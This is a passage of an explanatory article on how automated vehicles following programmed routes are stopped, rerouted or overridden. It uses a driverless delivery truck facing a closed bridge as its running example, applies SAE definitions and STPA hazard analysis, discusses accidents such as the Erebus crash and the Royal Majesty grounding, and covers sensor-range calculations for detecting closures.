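# Stopping, rerouting and overriding automated vehicles that follow a programmed route

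## What is fixed in advance and what can still be changed

An automated vehicle is a car, truck, train, ship or aircraft in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Nearly all such vehicles travel to a destination set before departure, and many also follow a route set in advance. This works as long as conditions match the data used to plan the route. When a road floods, a harbour shuts or a police officer turns traffic back, somebody or something must stop the vehicle, reroute it, or override it, which means replacing the automation's decision with a command from a person or another system.

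Suppose a driverless delivery truck is programmed to drive 10 km from a depot to a warehouse, crossing the north bridge at km 6. The city closed that bridge an hour ago, but the truck's map still shows it as open. A second route, over a south bridge, is 16 km long. If the truck receives news of the closure before departure, the detour adds 6 km to the trip. If it never receives the news, it can be in perfect working order and still drive up to a barrier or, if the road crew hasn't put one up yet, onto a bridge that may not hold its weight.

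### Three layers of decision

Engineers commonly divide driving into three layers, following a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. The engineering body SAE International (2021) adopts this division in J3016, the document that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The strategic layer covers whether, when and where to go, and by which roads. The tactical layer covers manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed, changing lanes or overtaking. The operational layer covers the split-second corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that keep the vehicle on its path. For the truck, the choice of the warehouse and the north bridge is strategic, its path along the lane and around a parked van is tactical, and the turning of its wheels is operational.

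Software tends to be divided in the same way, with different names. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) summarises a scheme in which "mission planning" uses the vehicle's satellite position and a map of the road network to find a route to the destination, while two other planners handle the traffic situation and moment-to-moment motion. Researchers have given mission planning less attention than the other two. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) leaves it out as a well-discussed problem because ordinary satellite navigation devices already replan routes. Finding the second-best route on a map is easy, but a navigation device in an ordinary car gives directions to a driver who can see the barrier, and the truck has no such driver.

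A system can be very flexible in the lower two layers and completely rigid in the first. The definitions in J3016 allow for this. Its central term, the dynamic driving task, covers all the real-time tactical and operational work of driving but excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do this whole task on a sustained basis. The truck can therefore meet the definition in full without being able to change its route. It can wait for a cyclist, steer round a fallen branch and slow down for rain, but it may have no way to change a route that leads to a bridge it cannot cross.

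SAE excludes strategic choices because it says they belong to the user, even when navigation software makes some of them. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) likewise calls these choices "user-determined", whether the user makes them directly or sets objectives for a program that makes them. For a delivery fleet, though, the user is a dispatcher in an office or a dispatching program, and neither monitors the road.

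The layers can exchange information. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes a route planner that takes in traffic flows and blockages as well as the road network, and that computes alternative routes when an event triggers it or when the tactical layer requests them. When the truck's tactical software finds no passable path at the barrier, it has to report to the route planner that the bridge is blocked and request another route. Otherwise the lower layers can only wait or keep searching for a way through that doesn't exist.

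### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Designers build every automated driving system for particular operating conditions, including geography, weather, time of day and road features, which J3016 calls its operational design domain. One J3016 example, close to the running case, is a commercial truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its domain consists of daytime driving in the port and on the specific roads of the prescribed route, so a detour over a south bridge would be outside it. The width of the domain therefore determines how much of the route anyone can change.

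An automated driving system needs a fallback after a relevant system failure or an exit from its operational design domain. SAE defines this fallback as the user's response "to either perform the DDT [dynamic driving task] or achieve a minimal risk condition", or the system's own response of achieving that condition. The minimal risk condition is a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". On J3016's scale of automation from 0 to 5, Level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, so a truck with nobody standing by to drive it must be at least Level 4.

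The closed bridge fits these definitions badly. No part of the truck has failed, and if its operational design domain includes all the city's main roads, the truck is still within it. Neither trigger for a fallback clearly applies, yet the truck should not continue along its present route, so the two triggers are not a complete list of reasons to stop. A designer could add "open to traffic" to the domain, but the system would still face the original problem of detecting that a road is closed.

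The movement that leads to the stop is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote a regulatory definition under which the manoeuvre aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. They stress the word "aim". In their account, a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings may well reach a minimal risk condition without having performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, and even a proper manoeuvre may leave more risk than is acceptable.

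A stopped vehicle can be dangerous too. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and point out that a minimal risk condition may not meet this definition. If the truck halts at the barrier with its rear end across a junction, it is in a minimal risk condition but not a safe state. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that "minimal risk condition" covers both where a vehicle stops and what it does once stopped, such as whether its hazard lights are on.

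These terms are beginning to carry legal weight. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, sets requirements for triggering and executing minimum-risk strategies, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September 2026 revision of J3016, states explicitly that J3016 is not a safety standard. The wording quoted above comes from the April 2021 edition.

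### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Safety engineers have a second set of terms for what happens when something breaks. Stolte and colleagues found that these terms were used inconsistently in the automotive literature and proposed definitions based on two quantities. Let $f$ be a particular combination of faults. The first quantity, $o(f)$, is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its specified job, 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer does that job, and −1 otherwise. The second, $p_a(f)$, is the performance still available, which they compare with $p_{nom}$, the nominal performance of a system without faults.

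| Term | Condition | What it could mean for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$ | A spare computer takes over and the trip goes on as before |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$ | The truck continues at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | The truck pulls over, stops, and poses no unreasonable risk there |
| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | The truck loses its steering at speed |

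The labels apply to a given system and a given set of faults, so calling a whole truck "fail-safe" means little. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system driven by two motors. When one motor develops a fault, it stops producing torque, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the steering needs, the steering system as a whole is fail-operational for the same fault.

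All of this concerns faults, and the definitions assume that the designers specified the system adequately. The closed bridge is a different problem, because the truck has no fault ($f=\emptyset$) and counts as fully operational, yet it still drives to the bridge. A spare computer using the same map will compute the same route.

### Why the route stays rigid

A truck that keeps heading for the closed bridge may do so for any of three reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

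The simplest reason a vehicle follows a bad route is missing information. Suppose the planner uses a satellite position and a map that is an hour out of date, and the north bridge has closed since the map was updated. The route over the bridge is still the best one on that map, so nothing inside the planner will look wrong. Fresher data would fix this, as would sensors that recognise a closure on the spot.

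In another version of this case, the system has the information but is not permitted to act on it. The truck's cameras may detect the barrier, or a traffic feed may report the closure, but the operational design domain includes only the roads on the prescribed route. Or the fleet's owner may allow only the dispatcher to change the route. The truck then stops at km 6 and stays there, and a bystander cannot tell whether it has detected the closure. The designers would have to widen what the system may decide and show that it can handle the additional roads, since better sensors would not solve the problem.

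Finally, a person such as a police officer standing at the bridge may know what the truck should do but have no way to make it do so. J3016 mentions an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign. It does not count that officer as a remote driver, because the officer only creates conditions that the vehicle senses. Whether the announcement has any effect depends on how the software interprets it.

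People can intervene from a distance in two recognised ways, remote assistance and remote driving. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remote person that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle meets unannounced road works and the assistant supplies a new path around them. In remote driving, the person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

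A remote assistant may send the truck revised goals, but choosing its destination or departure time counts as dispatching, even if the same employee does both. Giving the truck a path around some cones is clearly assistance, and sending it to a different warehouse is clearly dispatching. Sending it to the same warehouse by way of the south bridge falls somewhere in between, since SAE elsewhere lists route choice among the strategic decisions. If a company gives the two roles to different people, the person who sees the barrier on the camera may not be able to change the route.

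A command channel can also fail while a remote operator is guiding the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches road works outside its operational design domain, the conditions its automated driving system was built for, and calls a remote operator, who begins to guide it through. The radio connection then degrades, and the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The automated driving system cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre either, because the vehicle is already outside that domain.

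### Where stopping is possible

J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, and its "stable, stopped condition" is a road vehicle's idea of safety. It transfers unevenly to other vehicles.

A train may need a kilometre or more to stop and cannot steer around anything. Stopping is usually safe, however, because the signalling system holds back the following trains, so railway engineers have long designed brakes to apply when the brake pipe loses air pressure. Stopping can still be dangerous in some places, such as a smoke-filled tunnel. Signallers set the points, so a train cannot change its own route, and its strategic layer is almost entirely outside the vehicle.

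Ships lose speed slowly, and once a ship has stopped, wind and current begin to move it. An anchor helps only where the water is shallow enough. A ship in a narrow channel may therefore not stay in place after stopping, and keeping its engines and steering working can be safer.

Cars and trucks can stop within seconds almost anywhere, which is useful but can be dangerous when other traffic is close behind. The right way to stop depends on where the vehicle is and why it is stopping. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary published by the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once.

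An aeroplane cannot stop until it has landed. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, called a system fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, and fail-operational if it must keep providing a minimal level of service despite the failure. Stolte and colleagues use "fail-operational" more strictly, but Kopetz's distinction captures the difference between a train and an aeroplane. Designers who can rely on a nearby safe state can switch things off, whereas an aeroplane's designers have to keep enough of the aircraft working to reach a runway, or a different one if the planned runway is closed.

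### Too little override and too much

The police officer at the bridge needs more power to override automated vehicles, because the truck is standing in a lane that fire engines may need and the officer cannot move it. Passengers in a vehicle without driving controls may be hardly better off. SAE suggests that such a vehicle could have an emergency stop lever, which would make the system either reach a minimal risk condition or stop the vehicle in its path. But passengers could not use the lever to request a U-turn or a stop somewhere else.

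The opposite danger is that the vehicle carries out a command it should have rejected. In another of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. That command is safe because the bag is empty. But suppose the assistant sees a plastic barrier in front of the north bridge, mistakes it for a leftover from last week's road works, and sends the truck through. The truck was right to stop, but the assistant overruled it with worse information. An intruder with access to the same channel could deliberately send the truck through in the same way.

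Even a legitimate command can be dangerous at the wrong moment. SAE allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control if the user asks for it in a tight curve, or in a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. It also accepts that designers may bar users from performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of crashes.

Because the same channel carries both useful and harmful commands, giving each command its own authority limit helps a designer more than deciding on "more override" or "less override" in general. An authority limit restricts how far, how fast, how long or under what conditions a command takes effect. Railways and aircraft makers already use such limits. For the truck, remote staff might be free to choose any open road within the operational design domain, while a command to pass a barrier might need confirmation from the road authority and then apply only at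 walking pace for the next fifty metres. Stop commands also need a limit, since a truck that receives one on a railway crossing should clear the tracks before stopping.

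## Listing what a programmed route takes for granted

A stored route is little more than a list of road sections, but whether it works depends on a much longer list of conditions, most of which are not in the file. For the truck to cross the north bridge at km 6, the bridge must be open when the truck arrives, not just when the dispatcher planned the trip, and it must bear the truck's weight. The truck's satellite position must be right, and its map must be the version the dispatcher looked at. News of a change must also be able to reach the truck in the few minutes it takes to drive 6 km.

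A designer can check the conditions a route takes for granted once someone has written each one as a statement that could turn out false, along with the evidence for it, the age of that evidence, and the person or system that would first detect a change. For example, "the bridge is open" becomes "the north bridge is open to a truck of this weight at 14:15, according to a city road feed last updated at 13:00". The longer version makes it obvious that the entry would not reflect a closure at 13:15.

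The longer the list of assumptions, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. Suppose the route depends on 40 conditions, each of which holds independently on 99.9% of trips. All of them hold on $0.999^{40} \approx 96\%$ of trips, so at least one fails on roughly one trip in 25. Real conditions are not independent, though. A flood that closes the north bridge may well close the south bridge too, so failures tend to occur together on the days when the truck needs its detour.

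### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) treat both this standard and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, as ones a manufacturer must meet to show that a design is up to date. The closed bridge falls under ISO 21448 because the truck has no fault.

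The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the designers know of them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. A cyclist in the truck's lane is known and safe if the designers have thought of it and tested the response. A bridge that closes after the last map update is unknown and unsafe if nobody on the team has considered it. It becomes known and unsafe once somebody writes it down, and known and safe once the designers have fixed the problem and checked the fix. If nobody foresaw a flock of sheep on the approach road but the truck brakes for it anyway, that scenario is unknown and safe.

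A scenario described too broadly can hide an unsafe case. "Bridge closed" covers a bridge with a lit barrier and a flagman, and also a bridge with no barrier on a wet night. The truck may handle the first safely and drive off the edge in the second. If a team tests only the bridge with the barrier and then marks "bridge closed" as tested, the unsafe scenario stays in the unknown group even though the team's list shows it as finished.

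### STPA on the delivery truck

ISO 21448's four groups classify scenarios that someone has already thought of. To identify scenarios in the first place, many engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a program gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances or failed to give one that was needed.

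The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that nobody involved will accept. For the truck these include death or injury, damage to the truck or the bridge, a delay to emergency services, and undelivered goods. From the losses the analyst works back to hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough, and that the designer has some power to prevent. The closed bridge itself does not qualify, because the truck's designer cannot keep bridges open. Two hazards that do qualify are:

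- **H1:** the truck is on a section of road that cannot safely carry it.
- **H2:** the truck is standing where others may hit it or need to get past.

Each hazard implies a rule for avoiding it. H1 implies that the truck must not enter a section without current evidence that the section is open.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers give commands to which and what feedback each receives. The city closes roads and publishes notices, a map company turns the notices into data, the dispatcher assigns the trip, the route planner picks the roads, and the tactical software drives. Each controller acts on a process model, STPA's term for its picture of the thing it controls. The route planner's process model is the map. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes the problem. For example, if the map company sends its data to the truck once a night, news of a closure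 at 13:15 cannot reach the truck by 14:15.

Once the diagram is drawn, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. In STPA, this can happen in four ways: the command is not given when needed, is given when it does harm, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough.

| Command | Absent when needed | Present when it does harm | Early or late | Too short or too long |
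|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue over the north bridge | The truck waits on a railway crossing although the road ahead is clear (H2) | The bridge is closed (H1) | Permission arrives before inspectors have finished checking the bridge (H1) | Permission for one crossing stays in force after the bridge closes (H1) |
| Stop | The truck nears the closed bridge and nothing halts it (H1) | The truck is already on the bridge, and the span under it is weakening (H1, H2) | The truck brakes too late to halt before the edge (H1) | The truck keeps standing in the lane when a fire engine needs it (H2) |
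| Take the south bridge | The closure is in the data, but the truck carries on to the barrier and blocks the approach (H2) | The south bridge has a weight limit below the truck's weight (H1) | The command arrives after the last junction where the truck can turn off (H2) | The planner drops the detour halfway and sends the truck back north (H1) |

A designer is most likely to miss the entries for "stop", because stopping looks like the cautious choice. Suppose the city closes the bridge because a support has cracked, and the news reaches the truck when it is halfway across. A stop command that would have been right fifty metres earlier now keeps the truck's weight on the damaged span. This is why an STPA entry always includes the circumstances along with the command.

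The last step is to ask why a controller would give the unsafe command. The route planner might give "continue" at a closed bridge because nobody entered the closure in the city's feed, because the truck's copy of the map predates the entry, or because the closure reached the truck in a form that the planner treats as advice. The planner may also work correctly and send a new route that the tactical software never receives. Negating each of these causal scenarios gives an assumption for the list: the city enters closures promptly, the truck's copy of the map is current, the planner treats a closure as binding, and the new route reaches the tactical software.

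### Flight 901: the route changed after the briefing

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica hit Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. A single judge, Peter Mahon, conducted the official inquiry, published as the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981). *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline*, an April 1981 newspaper account, lists the factors he considered. Captain Jim Collins plotted the route on his own maps the night before the flight. About six hours before take-off, the airline changed the last leg, from Cape Hallett to McMurdo, and nobody told the crew. The briefed track ran down the middle of McMurdo Sound, but an aircraft following the new track below 12,450 feet would hit the mountain, according to erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*.

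*The Flight Path Controversy*, on erebus.co.nz, describes how one pilot loaded the stored route and both then compared the computer's waypoints with the printed flight plan. This check catches loading errors, but the printout the crew received that morning already contained the new coordinates, so the waypoints matched. The crew also checked their navigation in flight at the Balleny Islands and Cape Hallett, but this was before the altered leg began.

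The flight relied on the false assumption that the route in the computer was the one the crew had studied. The staff who changed the coordinates were best placed to notice the mismatch. The crew could have found it by plotting that morning's coordinates on a map, but they had little reason to, and the airline had not given Collins a topographical map showing the computer's track.

Whether this assumption caused the crash has long been disputed. Mahon called the change the "single dominant reason" and cleared the crew, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cover-up alleged in New Zealand's worst air disaster* reported, whereas the chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, had earlier pointed to pilot error. The altitude rules give Chippindale's case some support. erebus.co.nz's *The Erebus Flight Path Controversy*, which largely follows Mahon, gives the minimum safe altitude over Erebus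 as 16,000 feet and says that crews could go lower only in clear conditions or under radar guidance from McMurdo. At 16,000 feet the new track would have been harmless. An analyst would have to list the assumptions about both track and altitude, since the aircraft crashed only because it was on the wrong track and flying low. The dispute continued after both inquiries. NZHistory's *Finding the cause* records that the airline's chief executive apologised in 2009 for its failures, and that Collins's widow still hoped to clear his name.

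### Royal Majesty: a position that was no longer a measurement

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with an autopilot that steered along a programmed track. It ran aground near Nantucket the following night, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), contains an unusually full account of what the officers could see.

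About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the NTSB found that the autopilot's program could not detect those marks. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate and no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

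The assumption that the position came from satellites had been false for more than 33 hours when the ship struck the shoal. The drift averaged only about half a knot over that time, too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel. An independent radio system, Loran-C, worked throughout, but the officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS and treated Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed. The second officer testified that he did not use it to check GPS. The chief officer said he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since at a steady drift the ship would have been some 14 miles off by then.

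The officers missed other clues. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, assumed it was the buoy, and never confirmed it by eye. Lookouts later reported yellow and red lights, which the second officer acknowledged but did not act on. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the depth alarm would have sounded over earlier shoals if the crew had reset it from 0 to 3 metres on leaving Bermuda.

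STPA handles this case well. "Steer along the track" is a harmful command when the position is an estimate, and an analyst would first list the scenario in which the autopilot does not register that the position has become one. The designers of the two devices could have found this scenario by comparing their specifications. The officers had a harder task because every display they trusted used the same estimate, so their checks agreed with one another even though all were wrong.

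### Philip Paxson: a bridge that had been gone for nine years

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from a birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when his car went off the edge of a collapsed bridge. It fell about 20 feet into a creek, and he drowned. His family alleges that he was following Google Maps, which showed the bridge as passable although most of it had washed away in 2013. In September 2023, they sued Google for negligence, along with several companies they hold responsible for the bridge and the land (Schoenbaum, 2023).

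Two safeguards failed, the map and the barriers. WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* reports that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* reports that the highway patrol attributed the missing barriers to vandalism. Neither the state nor the local authorities maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company no longer existed. An automated truck designed to rely on barriers when its map was wrong would have had no barrier to detect, and a missing road surface is much harder to sense than a barrier.

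The family says that one resident reported the collapse twice in the autumn of 2020 through the app's form for suggesting corrections, and was told her reports were under review. It also argues that Google could have noticed from its own traffic data that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013. Checking for roads where traffic has stopped would be useful for any fleet operator, although a quiet residential road produces little data.

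In a control structure, such a form is a feedback channel, but it cannot support the assumption that the map is correct if nobody has to act on the reports by a given time. Wingate, in the same state, has a similar problem. Residents told WSOC-TV (*‘Man could have died’*) that an ambulance had hit a dead end on a private road that neighbours had repeatedly tried to have taken off the map, and the reporter confirmed that Google still sent drivers that way.

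No published report of a judgment or settlement in the Paxson case has come to light, so the claims about what Google knew remain allegations. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) raises the questions of whether Google owed drivers a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether there was contributory negligence. The last question could decide the case, because North Carolina law can deny damages to a person whose own carelessness contributed to the accident.

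### The reasons that no list contains

STPA fits all three accidents, but this is weak evidence for the method, because an analyst who already knows what went wrong will always find the right cell in the table. In each case, though, somebody already knew the missing fact or some device had already output it, and a diagram of who informs whom could have shown in advance that it had no way of reaching the person or program that needed it. An analysis finds this kind of gap most reliably, and is much less useful for events that nobody has thought of or for people and organisations the analyst has left out of the diagram.

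Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. They add a third class, "Unexpected, unconsidered by design", to the two usual ones, failures and the limits of the operational design domain. The new class has six entries. The truck examples below are illustrations.

| Entry | What it could mean for the truck |
|---|---|
| Temporary external specifications | Police close the approach road for a parade and announce it only by loudspeaker |
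| Foreseeable hazards that the designers did not consider | The bridge closes between the last map update and the truck's arrival |
| Hazards that the designers considered, but with values beyond their assumptions | The design allows for 20 cm of floodwater, and the approach road has 50 cm |
| Events or combinations beyond imagination, or ruled out as too improbable | A barge hits the north bridge during an outage of the traffic feed, and the detour floods |
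| Significant changes that no retrofit or update took into account | The city adopts a new kind of weight limit that the truck's map format cannot hold |
| Incorrect behaviour by occupants | A loader riding along pulls the emergency stop lever on the bridge |

Kröger and Brettin justify the class partly by arguing that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such triggers. This is true of the fourth entry but hardly of the second, which is foreseeable as worded. The class therefore includes both oversights and real surprises, and a designer should not excuse both as "unexpected". An STPA of the truck would have identified the late closure, and a yearly review of the list would probably identify the new weight limit.

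Such work reduces the number of unexpected scenarios but does not eliminate them. Kröger and Brettin mention STPA among the methods that represent complex systems better and could reduce the "unexpected", but they still consider some residual uncertainty probably unavoidable. They also do not claim that their own list is complete, and they drew it up for private cars, not delivery fleets. Nobody can count the scenarios still missing, because counting them would require already knowing what they are.

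A designer can still prepare for them by adding a rule that does not depend on any named cause. The Royal Majesty's officers could have seen that two positioning systems disagreed without knowing about the loose cable. Likewise, the truck's software could slow the truck and request help whenever the map and sensors seriously disagree, whether or not it can identify what has happened to the bridge.

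## Detecting that the way ahead is closed

The truck can respond to a disagreement between its map and its sensors only if it detects the disagreement in time. It may receive data about the closed north bridge while still kilometres away, which leaves time to take the south bridge. If it has to rely on its own sensors, it detects the closure about a hundred metres ahead, which may be enough to stop but is usually too late to turn onto another road.

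### Reports that arrive before the vehicle does

Many US road authorities publish roadworks in the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. An entry gives the stretch of road, the start and end times and the effect on traffic, such as "all lanes closed". It can also record whether anyone has confirmed that the work has started. If a crew starts late, the map shows an open road as closed, and the truck makes a needless detour. The map may also show a closed road as open if a crew finishes late.

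Delays in reporting a closure add up. Suppose a road crew takes 20 minutes to log a closure, the map company takes 10 minutes to process it, and the truck fetches new data every 5 minutes. The news can then take 35 minutes to reach the truck, so a bridge that closed in the 35 minutes before the truck arrives may still appear open. The north bridge closed an hour ago, so either the real delays are longer or a link has failed. The truck receives no closure notice when the bridge is open or when the feed has failed, so it can't tell the two apart. The feed therefore needs to send regular confirmations that it is working, and the designer needs to set how long the truck can go without one before the lack of a closure notice no longer counts as evidence that the road is open.

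Automated vehicles can fail to avoid even planned road closures. In April 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that operates in several US cities, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a product and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, publishes. Waymo's remedy included "operational changes that better identify" planned zones, but the company didn't explain in the report whether it had lacked information about the closures or had received it and still failed to keep the cars out.

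### Signs, cones and barriers

When the data is missing or late, the truck has to detect the closure on the spot. Some closures physically block the road, but many are only instructions to drivers not to proceed, and a sensor that measures free space will not detect those.

Cones, for example, can close a lane without physically blocking it. The US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the federal handbook on road signs and markings, recommends that the spacing in feet between cones along a straight closed lane be no more than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 55 mph the maximum is 110 feet, or about 34 metres, which leaves room for several trucks to pass between two cones. A person sees the cones as a line that closes the lane, but software has to work out that they belong together and which side of the line is closed.

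On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to the same filing with NHTSA. A program that treats each cone as a small obstacle can avoid hitting any of them and still drive into the area where people are working.

Software that correctly reads a "Ramp closed" sign must still match it to the right ramp on the map. A sign that a crew forgot to cover after finishing work looks the same as one that still applies. Barriers need less interpretation, but some are hard to detect. A chain across an entrance fills only a thin strip of a camera image, and most of the pulses from a laser sensor pass above or below it.

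### Comparing the map with the road

Software can also compare the map with what the sensors pick up and report where they differ. Researchers call this map-change detection.

Roads change so rarely that a fleet records mostly roads that still match the map, which leaves few examples of changes to learn from. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), John Lambert and James Hays searched thousands of hours of recordings from the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, and published the first dataset for detecting such changes. It covers six North American cities and is now part of the Argoverse 2 collection. To get enough training material, they altered correct maps, for example by deleting a pedestrian crossing, and trained neural networks to tell whether a map and a camera image matched. In tests, the networks also worked on real changes to a useful extent, which somewhat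 surprised the researchers.

Lena Wild, Rafael Valencia and Patric Jensfelt (2025) later argued, in *ArgoTweak*, that those artificial edits differ too much from the ways in which real maps go out of date. They built a dataset that combines sensor recordings with a current map and a realistic outdated one, and labelled each change to each map element. Models trained on it showed a much smaller gap between their performance on artificial and on real changes. The labels also matter for the truck, because a single score for "map out of date" does not distinguish a vanished pedestrian crossing, which is no reason to stop, from a lane boundary that now runs across the truck's path, which may be.

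Neither dataset is enough to determine whether a road is closed. *Trust, but Verify* concentrates on changes to lane geometry and pedestrian crossings, which last for months or years. When the city closes the north bridge for an afternoon, the lanes, kerbs and painted lines still match the map almost perfectly. The only difference is the barrier, and ordinary maps do not record whether a barrier is present. Map-change detection is therefore better suited to finding a rebuilt junction than a bridge that closed an hour ago. The truck needs a separate check for anything that blocks the way ahead or forbids entry.

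### Speed and sensing range

However the truck detects the closure, it must do so far enough away to stop. Let $v$ be its speed, $t$ the time between the closure coming into range and the brakes taking hold, and $a$ its deceleration. The truck covers $vt$ before it starts to brake and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so the range $R$ at which it detects the closure must satisfy

$$R \geq vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

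Solving for speed gives the fastest the truck may go for a given range:

$$v \leq a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2R}{a}} - t\right).$$

With $t = 0.5$ s and $a = 5$ m/s² (firm braking on a dry road), a range of 50 m allows 20 m/s and a range of 100 m allows about 29 m/s. Doubling the range less than doubles the permitted speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The last column shows what happens if a wet road halves the deceleration.

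| Detection range | Highest speed at $a = 5$ m/s² | Highest speed at $a = 2.5$ m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| 50 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 15 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 100 m | 29 m/s (105 km/h) | 21 m/s (76 km/h) |

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. $R$ is the distance at which the software reliably recognises this kind of closure, which can be far shorter than the sensor's advertised range. If the truck recognises a parked lorry at 200 m but a plastic barrier only at 30 m, the limit has to be based on 30 m. A bend or the hump of a bridge may shorten the range further.

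The time $t$ includes any checking the software does before it brakes. Designers prefer to wait for several sensor readings in a row, so that one bad reading does not trigger the brakes. At 20 m/s, each extra second of checking adds 20 m to the distance the truck needs to stop. If the truck's sensors reach no further than 50 m, the designer has to lower the truck's speed to allow for that second.

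### Why a gap is harder to see than a wall

Geometry makes it difficult for sensors to detect a hole in the road, such as the one left by the collapsed bridge in North Carolina described earlier, where the barriers were missing.

Suppose a sensor sits at height $h$ above the road, and the road surface is missing for a length $w$, starting at a distance $R$. The line of sight to the near edge points down at an angle of about $h/R$ radians, and the line to the far edge at about $h/(R+w)$. The gap fills the difference between the two:

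$$\theta \approx \frac{h}{R} - \frac{h}{R+w} = \frac{hw}{R(R+w)}.$$

From a sensor 2 m above the road, a gap in the road 10 m long spans a vertical angle of 0.38° at 50 m and 0.10° at 100 m. A wall 2 m high spans about 2.3° and 1.1° at the same distances. Doubling the distance halves the wall's angle but reduces the gap's to just over a quarter.

For example, suppose a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, has scan lines 0.1° apart vertically. At 100 m, about eleven lines hit the wall and one falls into the gap. If the software needs four lines to identify a gap, it will recognise this one at about 49 m, which limits the truck to just under 20 m/s on a dry road. If only a single 3 m slab is missing, the recognition distance falls to about 28 m and the truck's maximum speed to about 14 m/s (52 km/h).

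The gap also produces weaker evidence than a wall, which reflects lidar pulses back to the sensor. A pulse that enters the gap returns late from the river below or not at all, but pulses also go missing for harmless reasons, such as a wet road reflecting them away from the sensor. Water over a road is similarly ambiguous because its surface is flat, as a road should be, and neither a camera nor a lidar can reliably measure its depth.

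A designer can avoid some of these problems by having the truck treat a stretch of road as drivable only once its sensors have measured a solid surface there, rather than letting it drive until the software detects a hole. This rule covers kinds of hole that are missing from the training data, but it also makes the truck brake for many wet patches.

### Big Bayou Canot

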